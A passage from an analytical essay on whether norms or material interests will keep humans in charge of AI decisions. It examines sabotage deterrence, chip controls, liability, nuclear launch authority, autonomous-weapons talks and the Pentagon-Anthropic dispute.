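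A state could make the threat stronger by attacking things unrelated to AI, but this would bring the two countries closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only ballistic attacks would be left. Better defences would therefore make the norm more dangerous to enforce.

Threats of retaliation can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States announced in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence, which helped keep states from using nuclear weapons, could in this case protect a state that had delegated authority to AI.

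Current norms would protect it too. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI system as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that "norms adapt to strategic realities", and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The realist theory behind this reply, that norms follow interests, may prove right here. But Eisenhower and Dulles also expected people to accept nuclear weapons as ordinary once they understood the strategic situation, and most people did not.

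Another difficulty is knowing when to act. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had improved their algorithms, which are harder to watch than data centres. A government could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first.

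A developer can also approach full automation gradually. AI systems might first write the code, then choose most of the experiments, and finally do everything except sign off on the next training run. No single step would clearly justify an attack. MIRI would therefore set the limit much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats don't always need precise limits. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. They also say MAIM only needs to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states find something more stable. These are reasonable points, and sabotage that only slowed a rival could give states time to reach an agreement. But a norm that has to last for generations can't depend on a temporary threat.

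Other researchers would reduce the prize for coming first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. According to another RAND analysis, a firm or country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it is better at managing AI risks and recovering from accidents. In the repeated game, a smaller prize for coming first means a lower T. If L is 2.5, lowering T from 5 to 4 lowers the required δ from 0.8 to 0.67.

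### Penalties that could reach firms and ministries

Governments could also punish delegation by denying chips to countries that allow it. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Under the proposal, member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. Critics worry that such clubs would widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

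Chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so governments can control them more easily than software. But the same chip can run a system that advises an official or one that replaces the official. Denying chips also does little to prevent delegation that needs few of them. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, but a ministry could run a system that decides benefit claims on a small fraction of that number.

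Sanctions have a similar problem with evidence. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This mechanism, called snapback, makes the penalty more credible because governments don't have to agree on it again after the violation. But while inspectors can measure how much uranium a country has enriched, they can't measure whether an official really thought about a file.

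Exclusion from markets is probably more promising for companies. A city could refuse to buy insurance from any firm that settles claims without human review, and a large country could require such review of every insurer that operates there. The rule would have to cover something an inspector can see, like the separate ballast tanks that made the limits on oil pollution work. An inspector could check workload, for example. An employee who signs 400 refusals in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each on average, which is good evidence that the employee isn't deciding much.

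Companies would try to satisfy the inspector as cheaply as possible. They might hire enough reviewers to meet the limit but discourage them from disagreeing with the system. An inspector could test for this by slipping in files with obvious mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, reaches further into ordinary business because the victims can bring the evidence. The insurer in the earlier example dropped its $20 human review because the review prevented only $10 in losses per claim. If courts tripled the cost of a mistake, the review would prevent $30 in losses per claim, and the insurer would keep its reviewers.

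Liability is a good way to make companies careful, but it punishes mistakes rather than delegation, so it is a poor way to keep people in charge once machines make fewer mistakes. If the system later made half as many mistakes, review would prevent only $15 in losses, and the insurer would drop it again. If the system became more accurate than its reviewers, liability could even encourage the insurer to stop them from overruling it.

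Most of these penalties work badly on ministries. A welfare office has no competitors and can't lose its customers, and if a court orders it to pay compensation, the money comes from taxpayers. Foreign governments have little reason to care who decides its cases. That leaves enforcement to domestic courts, legislators, auditors and voters. A government can also punish restraint, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military uses of the company's models.

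Every penalty also needs somebody willing to impose it. Denying chips costs the seller money, and excluding an insurer may leave its customers paying more for a policy. The people who bear these costs will probably accept them only if they object to delegation or fear its effects. These penalties may therefore depend on the norm they are supposed to enforce, whereas a government might order nuclear retaliation out of self-interest or anger.

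A norm and a penalty can also sustain restraint together when neither would alone. Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and L is 4. If managers dislike delegating enough to give up 1 a year to avoid it, T falls to 4 and L to 3, and they still delegate. If they have no such reluctance but face a later penalty of 1, T stays at 5 and L falls to 3, and they also delegate. With both, T is 4 and L is 2, and restraint holds for any δ of at least 0.5. So a weak norm could matter a great deal where some penalty already exists, even though it would fail the realist test of holding without one.

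### How a state can show its own restraint

If rivals can't punish a breach, they will want some assurance that it won't happen. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. Their subject is the use of AI against other countries, but a government that promises to keep humans in charge also has to convince others that it will keep its promise when it has much more to gain by breaking it.

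Patell and Guest warn that a country that gains enormous power from AI may no longer care about penalties that seem large today. Even a sincere promise isn't enough, they argue, because the country's intentions may change if new leaders take office or the old ones find power tempting.

Public promises are usually more credible because breaking them is embarrassing. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries can normally retaliate the next time they deal with the promise-breaker, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation again. In the repeated game, its δ, the weight on future rounds, would be close to zero.

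Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't work well either. Suppose the United States spends $10 billion on a programme to reassure China. A government that means to keep its promise would pay this to avoid a war, but one that means to break it would pay too, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough. So China learns nothing from the spending.

A deposit that the United States would lose by breaking its promise is more informative. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country where the United States has little control. Americans could use the chips remotely as long as their government kept its word, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't. The deposit would have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise, and making one that large may be politically impossible. A powerful enough country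 might also take its chips back by force.

More ordinary measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. Developers can't yet make systems follow these documents reliably, and foreign governments would have trouble checking for secret systems without the rule.

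Congress could also demand a larger role in decisions to use force, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed defined a significant armed conflict partly by whether it involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A fast attack carried out entirely by AI systems might not count. Delegation can thus weaken a legal restraint without anyone breaking it, if lawmakers assumed that humans would do the fighting.

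These measures can work without fully reassuring a rival. Suppose a rival rates the harm of being crushed at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 20. It should attack only if it puts the chance of being crushed above 20%. Measures that reduce its estimate from 25% to 15% would prevent the war, although the rival would still be far from trusting the United States. Patell and Guest think restraint is most feasible under this sort of uncertainty.

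A promise not to delegate is in some ways easier to demonstrate. A ministry could publish how often its officials overrule the system and let outsiders interview them. It could also switch the system off for a week every year and have the officials decide the cases themselves. If they no longer could, everyone would learn that the ministry had delegated more than it admitted. Armies would be much less willing to let a rival watch such a test.

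Some of Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would conflict with a norm against delegation. One is a weapon that can fire only after its own sensors detect an attack. Another is a mechanism that automatically cuts power to important military data centres if it detects that the United States has struck first. Rivals could trust this mechanism more if no president could stop it, but a false alarm would then do serious damage that no human had chosen. A human override would make the mechanism safer but would also let an aggressive president escape the penalty.

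## Existing limits on AI authority as a test of the two theories

Governments and companies already accept some limits on what AI systems may decide. Realists expect these limits to forbid things that hardly anyone wanted to do, while constructivists expect at least some of them to hold even after keeping them requires a significant sacrifice. The limits that best test the two theories are therefore those that require someone to give something up.

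### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). But according to The Edge Singapore, he said the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. He called the agreement "a good place to start".

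Promising not to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons requires little sacrifice. In ordinary circumstances a president gains little by delegating that decision, and a false alarm could destroy the country. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found the idea of an algorithm launching on its own "relatively easy to disavow", but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

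The nuclear powers were less willing to endorse a broader limit. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, which demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations summary of the session. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject among themselves first.

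The resolution covered more than Biden and Xi had promised. A nuclear command system includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that helps plan a response and the links that carry orders, and AI could be useful in all of them. As realism predicts, the United States and China had accepted human control of the final decision, which required them to give up little, but would not endorse a demand that covered everything leading up to it.

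But the vote is also slightly hard for realists to explain. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers opposed a non-binding resolution because it could still create expectations about their conduct. A government that thought such expectations had no effect could have voted yes and ignored them. Voting no also carried little risk, so their opposition is only modest evidence that the nuclear powers take norms seriously.

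American support for such texts has also depended on who was president. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which it said could lead to "a global governance regime".

The principle of human control has survived the change of president, at least in speeches. In September 2026 two members of Congress asked President Trump to secure a promise from Xi that AI would never launch a nuclear weapon by itself. They said the principle already governed American policy, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human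 involvement. That would cover conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones.

It is unclear how much the two leaders agreed. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the countries should keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that it had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that nobody can win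 a nuclear war, but announced no arms-control commitments.

### When human control becomes expensive

Human control would be a much greater disadvantage to a government if an enemy could cut its leaders off from their missiles. Suppose a cyberattack has a 5% chance of doing this. A system that launches automatically after a nuclear attack, and always works, raises the chance of retaliation only from 95% to 100%. If the cyberattack has a 60% chance of success, the system raises that chance from 40% to 100%, and a government that relies on deterrence will find it much more attractive.

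In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) put 580 wargame players in roughly this position. The players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state. In one scenario, an equally powerful neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

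The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they could probably disable the enemy's nuclear command system with a cyberattack, and teams in the second learned that the enemy could probably disable theirs. The third group learned that both were true, and the fourth that neither was.

The vulnerable teams did not rush to use their weapons before losing them. In the second scenario, no team that was only vulnerable launched a nuclear attack, compared with 21% of the teams that could only attack the enemy's system and 11% of those in both positions. But many vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch (pre-delegation) or decided to automate the launch. One planned to emphasise "dead hand orders", under which surviving forces would retaliate even if the leaders could not command them. Some teams wanted the enemy to know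 about these arrangements so that it would see no point in attacking the command system.

This result is a reason to doubt that the nuclear taboo will protect human control of nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues think the taboo remained strong in their games, and one team called firing the weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Yet players who were reluctant to fire first could still be willing to automate retaliation. The taboo can even conflict with a norm of human control, because automatic retaliation is one way to feel safe without striking first.

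There are several reasons not to read too much into the games:

- Schneider and colleagues give no figure for how many teams chose automation.
- Pre-delegation to an officer leaves the decision with a human.
- The imaginary cyberattack was deliberately more powerful than a real one would probably be.
- Only 16% of the players described themselves as having nuclear expertise.

Still, the games are evidence for the realist prediction that support for human control will weaken when it puts deterrence at risk. They also suggest a practical way to protect the limit, which is to reduce the risk it poses to deterrence. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with more independent routes for orders, so that no single cyberattack can stop leaders from communicating with their forces. A government with such a network has less reason to automate.

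### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a harder case because armies want them now. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, many of them already in service. For example, Russian forces have used the Lancet drone widely in Ukraine. It attacks by crashing into its target and reportedly includes autonomous targeting.

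In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such talks, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

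*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but the changes in wording are easy to follow. Supporters first gave up the promise of a binding protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" the instrument, and it would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. A group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding.

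The outcome fits realism and the selection argument, since the agreement that survived requires no army to change what it does. Some of the support for a treaty also came from states with little to lose. None of the seven sponsors appears in that list of military systems, although the list gives only examples. Large numbers are easier to reach when the General Assembly votes by majority. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records one such vote. But a count of states is weak evidence of a norm's strength if most of them are asking other states to give something up.

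On the other hand, one unwilling member can block an agreement under a consensus rule, so the failure in Geneva is poor evidence of the other members' views. Løvold thinks supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, such a treaty could leave out the major military powers and lose members that later feel threatened.

Governments can also define a limit so narrowly that they give up little by accepting it. One influential definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. Almost no existing weapon does this, so an army could support a ban on such systems and keep the weapons it has. A broader definition would be hard to enforce because some drones can attack with or without a human's approval, and an inspector who examined one would not know which mode a soldier had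 used.

Activists say armies have so far let drones strike independently only in selected instances, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This could reflect moral reluctance, but armies may also be waiting for the drones to become more reliable. If independent strikes become common as soon as reliability improves, unreliability was probably the main restraint.

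### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI developer Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and because Anthropic insisted on them, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models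 was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is good evidence against the idea that limits on AI appear only where they require little sacrifice. Anthropic may have expected to gain more from its reputation among customers and employees than it lost in defence work. But customers and employees would reward the company only if they cared about the limit themselves, so a norm would still be part of the explanation, as it was when Eisenhower worried about public opinion.

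A more serious problem for constructivists is that one company's refusal may not change what the military does. Suppose five companies could supply a suitable model, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing to let the military use it for autonomous weapons. The chance that all five refuse is about 33%. So a norm could strongly influence each company and still leave the military with a willing supplier about two-thirds of the time. The designation makes a willing supplier more likely, because other companies now know that they can lose more than a contract by refusing.

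The dispute is weaker evidence about what the Pentagon wants to do with AI. A government could intend to keep humans in charge of its weapons and still object to a supplier deciding the matter. The majority's reasoning about Anthropic's influence over its models fits this interpretation, and so does Bessent's claim two months later that humans should always be involved in major military actions. If the government kept humans involved in such actions even when an autonomous weapon would work better, the dispute with Anthropic would look like one about who sets the limit. If it didn't, the realist interpretation would look stronger.

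### Developers' promises

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up another limit when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which could have required it to stop even if its competitors carried on. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

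Realists can explain why the company kept one limit and dropped the other by comparing what it stood to lose from each. A developer that refuses two military uses loses some business, while one that pauses for a long time could lose its place among the leading companies.

The two limits also differ in how much they depend on what others do. Someone who thinks it is wrong to build a machine that kills without human control can refuse even if every competitor agrees to build one, just as a doctor can refuse to help with an execution that will go ahead anyway. A pause is mainly a way to prevent a bad outcome, and it may achieve little if competitors continue. A developer that sincerely wanted to prevent the outcome might therefore drop a unilateral pause and support one that binds everyone.

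Some of the industry's employees support steps in that direction. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is directly relevant to delegation because automated development means letting AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

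Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues requires fairly little sacrifice, and the signers asked for tools to control the pace, not for anyone to stop work. Realists would also expect people in a prisoner's dilemma to ask for an outside enforcer. The letter is therefore weak evidence that its signers would accept a personal loss to keep humans in charge, but better evidence that many people who build these systems don't regard ever-faster automation as an unquestioned goal of their profession.

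The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, commits its signers to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

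A company that can decide when testing is appropriate has given up very little, so the Call is the sort of agreement realists expect. The alerts could matter more. If companies regularly report serious incidents, they will have to agree on what counts as one, and they might include cases where a system took a decision away from its operators. A company would then find it harder to treat such a case as an ordinary software fault. But companies could define incidents so narrowly that they rarely had to report any.

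### How weak limits could change interests

Constructivists claim that limits which require little sacrifice now could change what governments and companies later want. They would not expect a new norm to override a large material interest immediately. The nuclear norm also began with inhibitions that American leaders resented and hoped to destroy.

This could happen, for example, if officials came to treat "a decision without a human" as a special kind of act, as they treat nuclear weapons as a special kind of weapon. They might then refuse to let AI make such decisions without weighing the advantages of doing so. The Biden-Xi statement separates the decision to use nuclear weapons from other decisions that AI might make. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

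A category can also make the acts it leaves out seem more acceptable. Suppose a president must approve every launch, but AI systems decide which warnings to pass on and which responses to recommend. RSIS warns that operators under pressure may rely too much on recommendations that appear objective. A president with a few minutes to decide and no other source of information might approve whatever the systems proposed. The state would have kept its promise of human control but, in practice, delegated the decision to AI. Resolution 80/23 is better designed to prevent this than the Biden-Xi statement because it covers the whole command system. That breadth may be one reason the nuclear powers resisted it.

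Engineers' professional identity could influence what they build, much as stigma helped keep armies from preparing to use gas. If skilled engineers thought that no decent member of their profession would build an autonomous weapon, the weapons might work less well and armies would have less reason to want them.

AI makes this harder than gas did. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* points out that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and that researchers often don't know their work may end up in a weapon. An engineer who improves the way a delivery robot recognises pedestrians may also be helping a drone recognise soldiers. Engineers' reluctance is therefore unlikely to stop the underlying technology from improving, so it would have to affect how armies and companies use a system.

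The burden of proof has shifted furthest on nuclear launch, where anyone who proposed letting AI decide would have to explain why a government should abandon a principle that American and Chinese leaders have publicly endorsed. Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-armed states to publish national policies affirming human control, and publishing them would make a reversal more conspicuous. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026) reports that the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control in early December 2026. For autonomous weapons, the burden still falls on those who want a limit. In Geneva they had to persuade every state, and Anthropic had to defend its conditions in court.

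The table lists some observations that would support the constructivist case and that realists would find hard to explain.

| Observation | Why it would count |
|---|---|
| A nuclear power discovers a serious weakness in its command system, rejects a cheap automated launch system and pays more for a sturdier network | It would be paying to keep a human in charge |
| An army still requires human approval for drone strikes after its own tests show that drones do better without it | Unreliability could no longer explain the restraint |
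| Several developers refuse the same military use after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and new chief executives keep the refusal | The limit would have survived a known penalty and a change of leaders |
| Private records show officials demanding special reasons for any proposal to remove the human, even when the expected results are the same | The officials would be reacting to delegation itself |

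A researcher would still have to check for other explanations. For instance, a nuclear-armed state might reject automation because it feared false alarms, so the best test would be whether it would reject a system that its own experts considered safe.

Nobody has yet reported an observation like these, but most of the limits are only a few years old. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than developers improve it, because they have to change their training, doctrine and routines. If so, a norm about military decisions has some years to develop before the temptation to break it is strongest. A norm about who approves loans or settles insurance claims may have less time, since a company can often hand such decisions to AI without such extensive changes.
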